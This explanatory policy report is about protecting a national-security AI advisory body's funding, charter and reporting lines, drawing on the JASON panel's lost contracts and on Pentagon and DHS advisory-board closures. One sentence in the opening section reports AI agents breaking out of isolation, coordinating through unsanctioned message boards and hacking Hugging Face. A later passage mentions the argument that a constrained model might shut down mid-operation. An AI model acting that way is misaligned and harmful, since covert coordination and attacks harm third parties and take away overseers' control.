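# Protecting a national-security AI advisory body through its funding and reporting lines

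## What the body does and how it can be silenced

A national-security AI advisory body is a group of outside experts with security clearances who study the AI that a military or intelligence agency uses and recommend what the agency should change. It cannot issue binding orders. The deploying agency is the one that buys and uses the AI systems. The sponsor is the office that holds the body's contract or charter and pays its running costs. The sponsor is often part of the deploying agency, so the officials who receive an unwelcome finding also decide whether the experts who made it have work next year.

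American defence officials have taken outside advice in this way for decades. The Defense Science Board, about 70 years old, wrote reports on subjects such as reforming weapons testing. The Defense Innovation Board, which was founded in 2016 and drew members from technology and finance, proposed ethics principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*.

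A body devoted to AI would do narrower work. Suppose a command wants to field a software agent that drafts strike plans. The body's staff would read the classified test records, question the engineers and operators, and ask for more trials where the records are insufficient. The members would then debate what the evidence supports and send the agency a report recommending that it field the agent, field it with a human check at a certain step, or wait.

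The government already has a standard for such a review. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the national-security agencies on 5 June to adopt only AI "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing outside the conditions its makers intended. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour towards their objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable one. Developers have already lost control of AI agents outside the military. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Federation of American Scientists recounted in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026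 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

The running example is a hypothetical board with nine part-time members, twenty staff and a budget of $12 million a year, which it spends at a steady $1 million a month.

### Why the deploying agency is a poor sole judge

Officials at a deploying agency know the mission, hold the data and will answer for an accident, but they also have orders to move quickly. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do.) He asked for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release and for monthly reports on deployment speed. The department is to base future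 funding mainly on figures for usage and mission impact. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers", and he set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

A programme manager who holds back a system over a doubtful test result will therefore score badly on the measures that decide next year's funding. The Barrier Removal Board could also waive the duty to consult outside experts if that duty existed only in department policy.

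The same strategy gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which stops suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation the month before, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation.

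The appeals court majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. How likely that is depends on how particular models behave. Neither party is well placed to settle the question, because the supplier is defending its contract terms and the department is defending its blacklist. An advisory body could assess the risk without having a product to sell or withhold.

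On 2 June the President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, a large part in judging new AI models. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It authorizes no licensing requirement. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified benchmark that the agency helps to write. In August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

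The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to taking AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". It argued that under the order, one agency both helps to set the standard and rules on which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake in either direction.

Some people who have done this work think the general worry is overblown. A former senior defence official told Washington Technology that the armed services do the initial testing themselves and care more than any Pentagon office about not harming their own people. On that view, the Pentagon's decision to cut its test-oversight office by about half in May 2025 was not a problem in itself. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, argues in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and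 Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, that human commanders should stay accountable for military AI, and that experts from both parties have thought so for years.

This defence works best for failures that injure the service's own people soon after fielding. It works less well for failures that are rare, injure somebody else, or appear after the officer who approved the system has moved on. The former official's reassurance also holds only "as long as those standards remain high", and somebody has to be able to notice if they slip. Under NSPM-11, the defence and intelligence chiefs draw up the test methods and two White House officials review them. The memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help "as needed", which presumably means when an agency asks. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, broadly admires the memorandum but still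 wants Congress to fund independent evaluation.

### Four legal forms

When Congress authorizes an advisory committee, it makes choices about the committee's mandate, membership, powers, funding and termination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch*. The committee's legal form determines much of how it is funded and when it ends.

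| Form | Who creates it | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel under contract | An agency, by signing a contract | The sponsor, from its own funds | The sponsor |
| Committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | The President, an agency head or Congress | Usually the agency that hosts it | Whoever created it; for the President or an agency head, doing nothing for two years is enough |
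| Statutory board in the executive branch | Congress, by law | Congress, through an appropriation | Congress, though the President may be able to empty the seats |
| Body in the legislative branch | Congress, by law | Congress, from the money for its own branch | Congress |

**A panel under contract** is the quickest to set up because the agency needs no new law. The members usually work through a university or non-profit organisation that signs the contract and handles their pay. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the contractor, and the agency can also let the contract expire. JASON, a group of academic scientists that had advised the Pentagon for decades, ran into this weakness in 2019.

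Federally funded research and development centres are a larger version of the same arrangement. Universities and non-profits run them under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to use them to test models under the June order. It estimates this would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, well above the hypothetical board's $12 million, because the centres would run the tests themselves. The Federation argues that the centres have no stake in the result because AI companies do not control their revenue. This reasonably answers worries about the companies, but not about the sponsor, which does control the revenue. The Federation's fallback is a one-year pilot that agencies may then choose to renew.

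A committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 has a charter and a public legal basis, and it lasts only a short time. Congress, Presidents and agencies all create such committees, and call them task forces, panels, boards or councils, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. An agency that creates one on its own initiative must explain why its staff, an existing committee or a public hearing could not do the job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

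Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an advisory committee terminates after two years unless the President or officer who created it renews it, or Congress has set a different duration by law. Presidents can also order cuts across the government, as Bill Clinton did in February 1993 when he told every department to terminate at least a third of its committees not required by statute. The Act exempts the Central Intelligence Agency's committees, and those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the Director determines that national security prevents compliance. The exemption does not name the Department of Defense or the NSA.

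**A statutory board in the executive branch** is a small agency with its own staff and money, such as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the Department of Energy on the safety of nuclear weapons plants. No department can abolish such a board, but the President may be able to dismiss its members or may leave seats vacant until the board cannot act. A 2026 court ruling bears on the power to dismiss members. Drafters sometimes confuse this form with a committee that Congress orders an agency to host. The statute protects that committee's existence, but the agency still controls its staff and money. The Advisory Committee Act also applies to any advisory committee that Congress creates, unless the founding law specifically provides otherwise.

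**A body in the legislative branch** answers only to Congress. The best-known example is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The Pentagon and the White House cannot close such a body, but Congress can. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of scientific advice. Access is the harder problem, because an agency has less reason to open its test records to a body it neither created nor pays for.

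### Cancellation, shelving and capture

An official who dislikes a warning can abolish the advisory body or ignore the warning. With more patience, the official can get the body to stop producing warnings.

Contract cancellation means that the sponsor ends the body's working agreement. The equivalent for a chartered committee is letting its charter lapse. The early signs are clerical, such as a three-month extension where the body used to get twelve months, task orders that stop arriving, or a budget request that leaves the body out. On a three-month extension, the hypothetical board would have $3 million in committed funding, and its staff would start looking for other jobs well before the money ran out. Late renewal can also do damage, because once a committee's charter is due for renewal, the U.S. Code bars the committee from any action except preparing and filing the new one.

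The motive for a reorganisation is harder to judge. Early in 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Science Board into a single Science, Technology, and Innovation Board to "streamline" its approach. Washington Technology's account does not tie the merger to an unwelcome finding. But the Innovation Board had met in public and the Science Board in private, and the Pentagon did not say which practice the new board would follow. The timing of a merger or cancellation is better evidence of motive than the event itself. A cancellation a few weeks after an adverse report, with no complaint on file about the quality of the work, needs more explaining than one that is part of a government-wide cut like Clinton's.

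Shelving means that a finding lapses without an answer, publication or action, while the body carries on. It is easy because nobody has to sign anything. The signs are a missing written reply, a security review with no end date, and a recommendation repeated in the next report because nobody acted on it. The most serious sign is that the officials who approve a system for use have never seen the report on it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) similarly argued that government testing of commercial models is not meaningful oversight if the reviews have no consequences.

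Advice that an agency has formally accepted can lose its influence in much the same way. The January strategy does not mention the ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new memo. Washington Technology took this as a sign that the Pentagon was de-emphasizing the ethical use of AI, if not abandoning it. A current official told the outlet that the question of who writes the safeguards is a separate conversation.

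Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell when advice has been shelved. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) set out the resulting uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions*. If an adviser had objected to part of the framework, the public could not tell whether anyone had replied.

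An advisory body is captured when its questions, membership or conclusions gradually bend towards the interests of those it advises on. Congress has legislated against this in general terms. Under the U.S. Code, a bill that creates an advisory committee must require a fair balance of viewpoints and guard the committee's advice against inappropriate influence by "the appointing authority or by any special interest". Congress was stricter about the National Academy of Sciences, which convenes expert committees for agencies under agreements with them. An agency may not use such a committee's advice if any agency or federal officer actually managed or controlled the committee.

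The signs of capture build up over years:

- The sponsor's staff write the questions, and the questions shrink from whether to field a system to whether it meets its specification.
- Members who pressed hard do not get second terms.
- New members have consulting work with the agency or its suppliers.
- Drafts go to the sponsor early and come back softer.

Dependence can silence the body without anyone giving an instruction. Hatheway argues that academic AI researchers' reliance on corporate partnerships for computing power shapes which questions they ask. A long run of favourable reports is weak evidence either way, because the systems may be good. Successive drafts and the record of who chose the questions are better evidence.

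### Authorization, appropriation and line item

An authorization is a law that permits or directs a programme. It may state a sum, but it provides no money. An appropriation is a law that provides the money an agency may commit and spend. A line item is a sum listed separately in the budget or an appropriation for one named purpose.

Suppose Congress passes a defence authorization act that creates the board and authorizes $12 million a year for it. Once the President signs the act, the board exists in law but has no money to spend. Some months later, Congress appropriates $400 million to the department for studies and analysis. The department may pay the board the full $12 million, or it may pay $3 million, enough for three months, and spend the rest on other studies. If the appropriation act includes the line "$12 million for the AI advisory board", the department cannot lawfully spend that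 sum on anything else.

A President can assign work by order but cannot appropriate money for it. Both Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 carry the standard condition that agencies will act "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order relies on existing appropriations and that it is unclear how agencies will pay for their new duties. The Treasury, for instance, has to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities but had not specifically requested money for one in its budget for fiscal year 2027. An advisory board created by executive order would likewise have to draw its $12 million from funds its sponsor had already planned to use for other purposes.

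## How the JASON panel lost its contract and got it back

JASON began in 1960 as a group of 40 to 50 scientists who met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to work on technical problems that federal agencies brought to them. In 1995 its members concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear stockpile under the proposed ban on nuclear tests. That finding helped bring the treaty about, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019). JASON's members choose their own new members, which many government panels cannot do. A non-profit company, the MITRE Corporation, holds the group's government contract and handles its meetings, travel, clearances and secure rooms.

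JASON's Pentagon sponsor withdrew in 2002 and again in 2019. The contract that followed the second withdrawal reached its expiry date in August 2026.

### The dispute with DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, had paid for much of the panel's work for 42 years. Late in 2001 it insisted that the panel admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members refused because they decided that the three did not meet their standards. DARPA then cancelled its $1.5 million agreement, as Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reported.

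A DARPA spokesperson said the group was too focused on physics and could not adjust its priorities to the world after the cold war. Roy Schwitters, a physicist on the panel, called this nonsense and pointed to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers who had joined. DARPA may have had a point, since a group that picks its own successors can be slow to change. But DARPA could have asked for more computer scientists and let the panel choose them. Instead it demanded that the panel admit three particular people, which several members took as an attempt to gain some control over the panel's agenda.

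After about three months the panel was close to a contract with another Pentagon office, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversaw the department's whole science programme. The new contract was for somewhat less than DARPA's. The panel expected an annual budget of about $3.5 million, with less than half coming from the main sponsor. Other agencies, including the Energy Department and some intelligence agencies, paid the rest through the main sponsor's contract, and the panel could not easily collect that money without one.

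The panel kept choosing its own members, a defence against capture, and for some years the arrangement looked stable. When the panel was about 50 years old, Nature's *JASON past present and future* judged that its position "now seems secure". The article argued that a government that wants honest advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". In 2019 the research office ended the panel's contract.

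### How an umbrella contract works

The panel had an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, also called an umbrella contract. This type of contract names the contractor and sets the terms, the duration and the most that agencies can spend through it. Agencies then commission individual studies through task orders, which are small contracts with their own prices and funds. An official told Aftergood (2019), for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) article *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, that any agency could in principle commission a JASON study by opening another task order. The Central Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites) and the Census Bureau had all used the panel.

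The programme management order paid for running the panel, including the meetings that every study depended on, but not for any study itself. The contract that the Pentagon signed in 2021 gives an idea of how large this order was compared with the others. Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program*, a commercial record of federal contract data, lists one order of $30.7 million from April 2021, which appears to be the one for management. That order makes up two-thirds of the $46 million that agencies have committed under the contract. Over the next 15 months agencies placed 19 more orders, worth between about $30,000 and $680,000 each, including seven of about $205,000.

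A single study was therefore cheap, because somebody else had already paid for the staff and the secure rooms. Those fixed costs are also why a programme set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year could not run on just one, as a person familiar with JASON told Defense One.

Suppose the hypothetical AI board worked under an umbrella contract with a ceiling of $60 million over five years. Its sponsor would place a management order to pay for the twenty staff and their offices. The Energy Department could then order a review of an AI system at one of its laboratories for a few hundred thousand dollars. If the sponsor let the contract lapse, the Energy Department would still want the review and have the money for it, but it would have no contract to order through and no staff to do the work.

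### The cancellation in March 2019

The Pentagon started a competition for a new five-year umbrella contract in November 2018 and expected to announce the winner in mid-March. On 28 March, three days before the old contract ran out, it cancelled the competition. Hilton, the contracting officer, explained in a letter to MITRE, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (2019), that the research office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare, so a new umbrella contract "does not make economic sense at this time". She enclosed an amendment to extend the old contract's ordering period so that the office could commission the study. The management order would not continue, and the price of the study would include only the management it needed.

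Other agencies seem to have had no warning. On 9 April Representative Jim Cooper asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whether she knew that the Pentagon had terminated the contract. The NNSA, the semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, was trying to commission work from the panel. Gordon-Hagerty knew that "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more.

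The Pentagon denied that it had terminated anything. Its spokesperson, Heather Babb, said that the management order with MITRE was still active and would expire on 30 April, after which the research office would have no contract for the panel. She was right that this was not a termination, because the old contract had reached its end date and the office had chosen not to replace it. A law forbidding the Pentagon to terminate the panel's contract would not have helped, because the Pentagon could let the contract expire.

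### The Pentagon's reasons

Babb told Defense News, as the letter had, that the research office's needs had changed, that it needed only one study, and that a one-off contract made "the most economic sense". She said the department remained committed to independent technical advice. It did not rule out using JASON again, but other contractors would be able to bid for the same work.

For most of the old contract's life, the Pentagon paid to maintain the panel. Levinson, in *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, attributed all the spending from fiscal year 2014 to 2018 to the Pentagon, presumably counting money that other agencies had passed through its accounts. An office that wanted one study had some reason to ask why it should support about 60 scientists for everyone else's benefit.

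Some outsiders also questioned how useful the panel was. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, thought it was a problem to cut the government off from scientific expertise. But she wanted to know who had set the panel's tasks and whether policymakers could use the results, given the "dozens and dozens" of advisory bodies across government. A former intelligence official had come across one JASON study in more than a decade of work and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official saw no sinister motive in the cancellation.

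The economic argument is weaker because the saving was small. Spending on the panel averaged $6.6 million a year, by Levinson's count, while the Pentagon was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering, $9 billion more than the year before. Cost also doesn't explain the timing. If cost was the problem, the research office could have asked the other agencies to share the management order, or looked for another sponsor during the four months of the competition, but it did neither publicly.

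Steven Aftergood suspected that the panel's disagreements with government policy had contributed to the cancellation, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). He saw the decision as part of a wider trend against independent advice, since the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. But he was speculating, and he did not name a report that had caused offence. The official who had explained the contract to him did not know the reason, and the research office refused to discuss it with him. Retaliation is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. An indifferent sponsor could have made the same decision, with the same consequences for the panel.

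### The nuclear agency takes over

An NNSA spokesperson told Defense Daily, in *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*, that the agency planned three studies, on the ageing of plutonium, the detection of nuclear detonations and the cybersecurity of operating equipment. Plutonium ageing matters to the agency because American warheads contain plutonium in their cores and the country stopped explosive testing in 1992. Without the umbrella contract, the NNSA had no way to order the studies.

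On 25 April, four weeks after the cancellation letter, the Energy Department gave notice that it would award MITRE a short-term contract to run the panel. G2Xchange's *Synopsis/Notice of Intent to Sole Source to MITRE Corporation* (2019) reproduces the notice, which invited no competing bids. Physics World reported that the offer resembled the Pentagon's cancelled contract except in length. The new contract would start on 1 June and run for eight months, giving the panel time to find a permanent sponsor. The Pentagon's management order ended on 30 April, so the plan still left a one-month gap.

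The NNSA's stopgap kept the panel going for almost 22 months instead of eight. In January 2020 the agency extended the contract, which Defense Daily had valued at $5 million, for up to another year so the panel could finish its existing studies. The agency eventually committed $12 million, and the contract ran to 30 March 2021, according to Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*.

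The NNSA could act quickly because it had its own budget and contracting staff, and it wanted JASON's answers. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, presents the story as one of congressional intervention. However, the defence act that ordered the Pentagon to take the panel back became law on 20 December 2019, nearly nine months after the cancellation, and the panel might not have survived that long without the NNSA.

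The Pentagon cut off both JASON and the Navy's research advisory committee early in 2019. Supporters tried to restore both, but only JASON survived (Lobner 2019, updated 2020). Besides the Navy, the committee had no comparably important customer. This is only one pair of cases, and JASON also had a famous name and more supporters in Congress. Still, the hypothetical board would be in a stronger position if a second agency with its own money regularly ordered work from it. A board that examined only one command's strike-planning software would struggle to find such a customer.

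The change of sponsor also affected what the panel studied. FAS listed some of its 2019 work: the ageing of plutonium cores for the NNSA, biological threats for the Energy Department, and the security of fundamental research for the National Science Foundation. The list is incomplete, but it includes nothing for the Pentagon. A second sponsor can keep the panel running without preserving its scrutiny of the first sponsor's work.

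### Section 222 and the missing money

On 3 May 2019, members of Congress from both parties and both chambers wrote to the Acting Secretary of Defense. They warned that cancelling the contract could deprive several national-security agencies of sound advice, and said that "a permanent solution must be found". They were flexible about who should sponsor the panel, and suggested the research office, the Pentagon's acquisition office or the NNSA. FAS thought it pointless to force an indifferent research office to remain the sponsor when others wanted the role.

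The House version of the defence authorization bill required the Secretary of Defense, through the acquisition office, to "seek to enter into a contract" to support the panel. The Senate version had no such requirement. Negotiators from the two chambers kept a modified version of the provision as section 222 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020. As quoted by FAS, it required the department to engage the panel "on an ongoing basis, on matters involving science, technology, and national security", including ways to defeat existential threats and threats that technology amplifies.

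That wording answers the Pentagon's argument that it needed only one study, since an ongoing adviser does more than one. But it doesn't specify a sum or a minimum number of studies. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* covers the umbrella separately. In it, the negotiators wrote that they "expect" one agreement under which the Pentagon can manage several studies and other federal agencies can order their own. A conference report explains a bill but is not law, so other agencies' ability to order studies, which had made the panel useful to the NNSA, rested on that expectation.

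The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in its budget for fiscal year 2021. The House added $3 million for the panel's overheads, and that amount stayed in the final authorization bill that December. Even if the appropriators provided the money, it was less than half of what the government had been spending on the panel in an average year.

Section 222 probably helped. In late November 2020 the Pentagon confirmed that it would keep the programme and invite bids for a new contract, which it might never have done without an order from Congress. But the contract did not follow until March 2021, some 15 months after the act became law. In the meantime the Energy Department was the panel's main source of funds. If the NNSA had kept to its original eight months, its support would have ended about six weeks after the act became law.

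A drafter who wants to copy section 222 should therefore focus on the management order. The panel can keep operating as its customers change, as long as somebody pays its staff between studies. Neither a duty to consult the panel nor an umbrella contract with no orders under it provides that money.

### The 2021 contract and its expiry

MITRE was the only bidder for the new umbrella contract, which had a ceiling of $46,980,753. According to the award notice, as reproduced by Defense Daily, the client was the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the government would commit no funds when it signed the basic contract. All the money would come through task orders, as before.

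By early 2026 those orders had used about 98 per cent of the ceiling. The Pentagon then placed a management order worth up to $7,016,740, running from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov's contract record *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). An order of that size would not have fitted under the old ceiling, which is presumably why the department said in a notice of 10 March that it had found it necessary to raise it. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) reproduces the notice.

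The Pentagon also moved the last date for placing orders from 31 March to 27 August 2026, as HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* records. Orders placed before an umbrella expires can normally continue afterwards, so the management order should keep the panel's staff in place until the end of February 2027. Unless the Pentagon has extended the umbrella again or replaced it, however, agencies have been unable to order new studies through it since August. The panel was in a similar position in April 2019, with a management order still running and no umbrella to follow, but it had one month to find a solution then, compared with six this time.

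The panel's current sponsor within the Pentagon is uncertain. The 2021 award notice named the acquisition office, as the House had originally planned, and Federal Compass also lists that office as the buyer. The database HigherGov attributes the March 2026 order to the research office, which would mean that the panel had returned to the sponsor that dropped it in 2019. But HigherGov also attributes the 2021 contract to the research office, contradicting the official notice. Its record of that contract identifies the funding office by the initials of an older acquisition and technology office, which the Pentagon split into the two current offices in 2018, so the database may simply be translating an old code. The acquisition office is the last one that an official announcement named, and the evidence that sponsorship has moved back to the research office is weak.

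In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage the panel after MITRE's contract. Its notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, asked for expressions of interest by 4 June. The Pentagon intends to limit the competition to federally funded research and development centres and their university-affiliated equivalents, because of "the need for unbiased research". In 2020 it planned to let other non-profit organisations bid as well. Few organisations could take on the work at short notice. The winner will have to maintain an accredited facility for highly classified work and manage clearances up to the most restricted programmes, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

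This kind of notice tests the market without committing the government to buy anything. As of early December 2026, there is no known public notice of an award, a further extension or a lapse. The Pentagon may have signed a successor contract without announcing it, or it may still be choosing one. If it has neither signed a new contract nor extended the current one by 28 February, the panel will again depend on another agency being willing to pay for its staff.

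## Choosing the legal form and the length of the charter

JASON's sponsor dropped the panel by letting a contract run out. A board chartered under the Federal Advisory Committee Act is similarly vulnerable because the U.S. Code's *Termination of advisory committees* sets a two-year limit. Congress can remove that weakness with a statute, but a statute takes longer to obtain, and a badly worded one leaves the agency with nearly as much control as before.

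### Who can end a chartered committee

The current rules come from the General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal property and also oversees advisory committees across the government. The eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the online edition of these rules, lists four sources of authority for a committee:

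- Congress requires it by statute.
- The President creates it by directive.
- Congress authorizes an agency to create it but does not insist.
- An agency creates it under its general powers.

An agency head has no legal power to end a committee that Congress requires or the President has ordered, which the rules call non-discretionary. The agency head can end a discretionary committee, which is one that Congress merely authorized or that the agency set up for itself. The Secretary therefore cannot abolish the AI board if the law says that the Secretary "shall" establish it, but can if the law says "may".

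To end a discretionary committee early, the agency head need only determine that it has fulfilled its purpose, or no longer carries it out, and tell GSA the date it ended. The rules do not require the agency to tell Congress. Members who think the reason is false cannot sue under the rules, which expressly create no right enforceable in court.

Renewal takes more work because the agency head must certify in writing that the committee is "essential to the conduct of agency business" and that no other federal source already has the information it provides. The certificate also covers costs, membership and past accomplishments. GSA may comment on it, the White House budget office gets a copy, and the agency normally publishes a notice at least seven days before it files the new charter. Agencies do complete this process; the Department of War (2026) renewed the Air Force's scientific advisory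 board in the spring. But the requirement about other federal sources suits an AI board badly. A deploying agency that runs its own trials can truthfully say it already has a source of information about its systems, even though the board's purpose is to check that source.

Presidential committees depend instead on an order that Presidents have signed about every two years since the 1970s to continue a long list of them. The September 2023 order continued 37 committees until 30 September 2025. A board on such a list survives if the next order includes it.

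A statute has two gaps that a drafter can easily miss. First, if the law sets no duration, the two-year limit still applies. The GSA rules accept a duration that the statute only implies, but a board shouldn't have to argue about what the statute implies with an agency that wants to end it. Second, a statutory committee must file a new charter every two years, counted from the date of the founding act, and it may do no other work until the charter is filed. Because the rules have an agency official file the charter, an agency could stop a permanent board from working, at least for a while, by not filing it.

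### The merger of the Pentagon's two boards

On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved merging the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) described the change as a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups" that delayed results. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said the new board would provide "clear answers, not more bureaucracy", according to MeriTalk. The complaint about overlap was reasonable, since both boards advised the same leaders on technology. The Pentagon had dismissed the members of its advisory boards in April 2025, so few sitting advisers were left to object to the merger.

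In a notice of 19 February, the Department of War (2026) announced that it would establish the new board as a discretionary committee and then terminate the two old boards. It filed the charter on 25 February, six days after the notice. The usual minimum is seven days, but GSA can approve fewer. Under the rules, a discretionary committee is established when its charter reaches the House and Senate committees that oversee the agency, so the filing created the new board. Congress had no vote. The whole process took less than four weeks from the announcement.

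The Defense Science Board's age gave it no legal protection. When the Department of Defense last renewed the board's charter, in 2024, the notice cited only the department's own authority.

The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) gives the successor the same short term. The board ends when it completes its mission or on 25 February 2028, whichever comes first, unless the department renews it. The charter lists an estimated cost of about $7.1 million a year, with three full-time staff. The board works only on written tasks from the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, and it does not advise on individual procurements. A government official approves every agenda and can adjourn any meeting.

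Under a charter like this one, the hypothetical AI board could not open its own inquiry into the strike-planning agent. It also could not consider whether the command should buy a particular company's agent, even if asked to.

The new board started work quickly. It had 33 members by late May, according to Executive Gov. The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a three-day closed session in Huntsville, Alabama, from 12 May. The closed session looks more like the Science Board's practice of meeting in private than the Innovation Board's practice of meeting in public, but a single meeting doesn't establish a policy, and the charter still expects open meetings unless a legal exemption applies.

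### The Homeland Security dismissals

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further a year earlier. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. In his memo, quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025), he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources".

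The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members in the middle of an inquiry. The board was created on President Biden's order to investigate major cyber incidents, and its members came from inside and outside government. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in late 2024 it had begun to examine how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, broke into nine American telecommunications companies. Nine days after the memo, Senator Gary Peters protested in a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) that the removals had "significantly impacted" the investigation. He accepted that every President may choose advisers, but objected to removing all the members with no successors ready.

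New administrations of both parties dismiss advisers. Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had fired and replaced the members of the department's main advisory council, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025). Huffman's memo was unusual because it was so broad and because it ended an inquiry into an intrusion that the government was still trying to understand.

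Peters attached a list of 35 DHS committees with the legal basis of each. Congress had created 20 of them, and the January memo removed the members of those 20 along with everyone else. In March the department abolished eight committees. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) names none of the 20. Seven of the eight are on Peters's list: five rested on agency authority, one on a law that authorized but did not require it, and one on a presidential order.

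The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, the committee on the list most like the body discussed here, was the one that rested on a presidential order. Biden's 2023 order on AI called for it, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A presidential directive protects a board from an agency head only as long as the sitting President wants to keep it.

The notice came too late to give Congress useful warning. The terminations took effect on 7 March, an official signed the notice on 10 March, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 13 March. Two days before the terminations, the department had renewed its main advisory council with fewer seats and new terms of office. Its power to end discretionary committees thus also let it choose which ones to keep. Other departments used the same power, and the Department of Agriculture's *Notice of Termination of Seven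 Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) followed in May. In its account of the science committees that closed that year, AIP, the American Institute of Physics, noted that senior officials can eliminate the many committees not established by statute, whereas those Congress established are hard to close.

A committee may still exist but be unable to work. WorkBoat's *Trump administration dismisses members of all federal maritime advisory committees* reports that meetings of nine maritime committees that advise the Coast Guard were put on indefinite hold after the January memo. Peters's list shows that Congress created the committees on towing, navigation and fishing safety, among others. These committees still existed by statute but had no members to attend meetings, so the rules on appointing and removing members need as much care as the founding clause.

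Peters's letter describes a school safety board as mandated by Congress in 2022, but the attached list puts the same board under agency authority. If a senator's staff can classify a board in two ways, an agency's lawyers can choose the classification that lets them close it.

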